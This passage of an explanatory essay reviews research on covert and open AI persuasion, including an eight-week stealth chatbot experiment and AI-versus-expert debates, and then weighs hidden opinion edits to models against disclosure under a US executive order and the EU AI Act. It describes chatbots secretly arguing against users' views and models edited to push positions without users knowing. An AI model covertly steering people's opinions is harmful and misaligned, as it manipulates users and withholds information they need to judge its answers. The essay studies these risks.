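A model can express an opinion without persuading anyone. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

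| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The experiment is the best available evidence on how much a covertly opinionated chatbot affects people in ordinary use, and it suggests that the effect is small. This is probably because people seldom discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot. Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant did shift its users' views on a topic, but everyone in their experiment was writing about that topic.

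A small average effect can still matter for a service with many users. If a shift of one percentage point held across ten million people, 100,000 would change their answer. But the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view. A real campaign would argue for the same view to everyone, including people who already agreed and could shift little further.

The danger is greater when a user chooses to discuss the issue at length. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Much of the AI systems' advantage came from presenting more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

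The quality of the reasons an edited model gives for its new opinion therefore matters. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that when conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the effect depended mainly on evidence and reasoned counterarguments. An edited model that states its new opinion in one sentence, as many did in Cao and colleagues' tests, would probably persuade few people, but one that also produces convincing evidence could do more harm.

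### Open changes, hidden changes and the rules

People have good reasons to change a model's opinions. Models differ in the positions they take, so a developer may want to correct a slant or a refusal to discuss a subject. A user may want help writing a speech from their own point of view, and a charity may want its chatbot to support its cause. In each case the change can be public, or the person affected can ask for it.

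The main objection to hidden changes is that they deprive users of information they need to judge an answer. A reader who knows a newspaper's politics can look for another source, but the user of a covertly edited model has no such warning. A hidden edit is objectionable because someone chooses a position for other people's chatbot and conceals the choice, not because the opinion is in the weights, since ordinary training also gives models opinions that no document lists.

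Disclosure may not make people harder to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, participants who knew that the AI would try to persuade them lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 9.1 points, an effect not detectably smaller than in the standard conversation. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so warnings might work differently when its claims are false. Disclosure would still let people choose another chatbot, and let journalists and researchers check the one in question.

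Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, comes close to requiring either neutrality or disclosure in the language models that US federal agencies buy. It does not cover chatbots that companies sell to the public. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A persona prompt written by the user would meet this condition, but a secret edit in favour of a tax would not. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable. An agency can therefore read a prompt for itself but mostly has to rely on the vendor's account of an edit.

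The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not to tell them about its opinions. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm. A model that subtly favours one tax policy would probably not meet that threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. A two-second edit uses almost no computing power, so it generally would not bring those duties.
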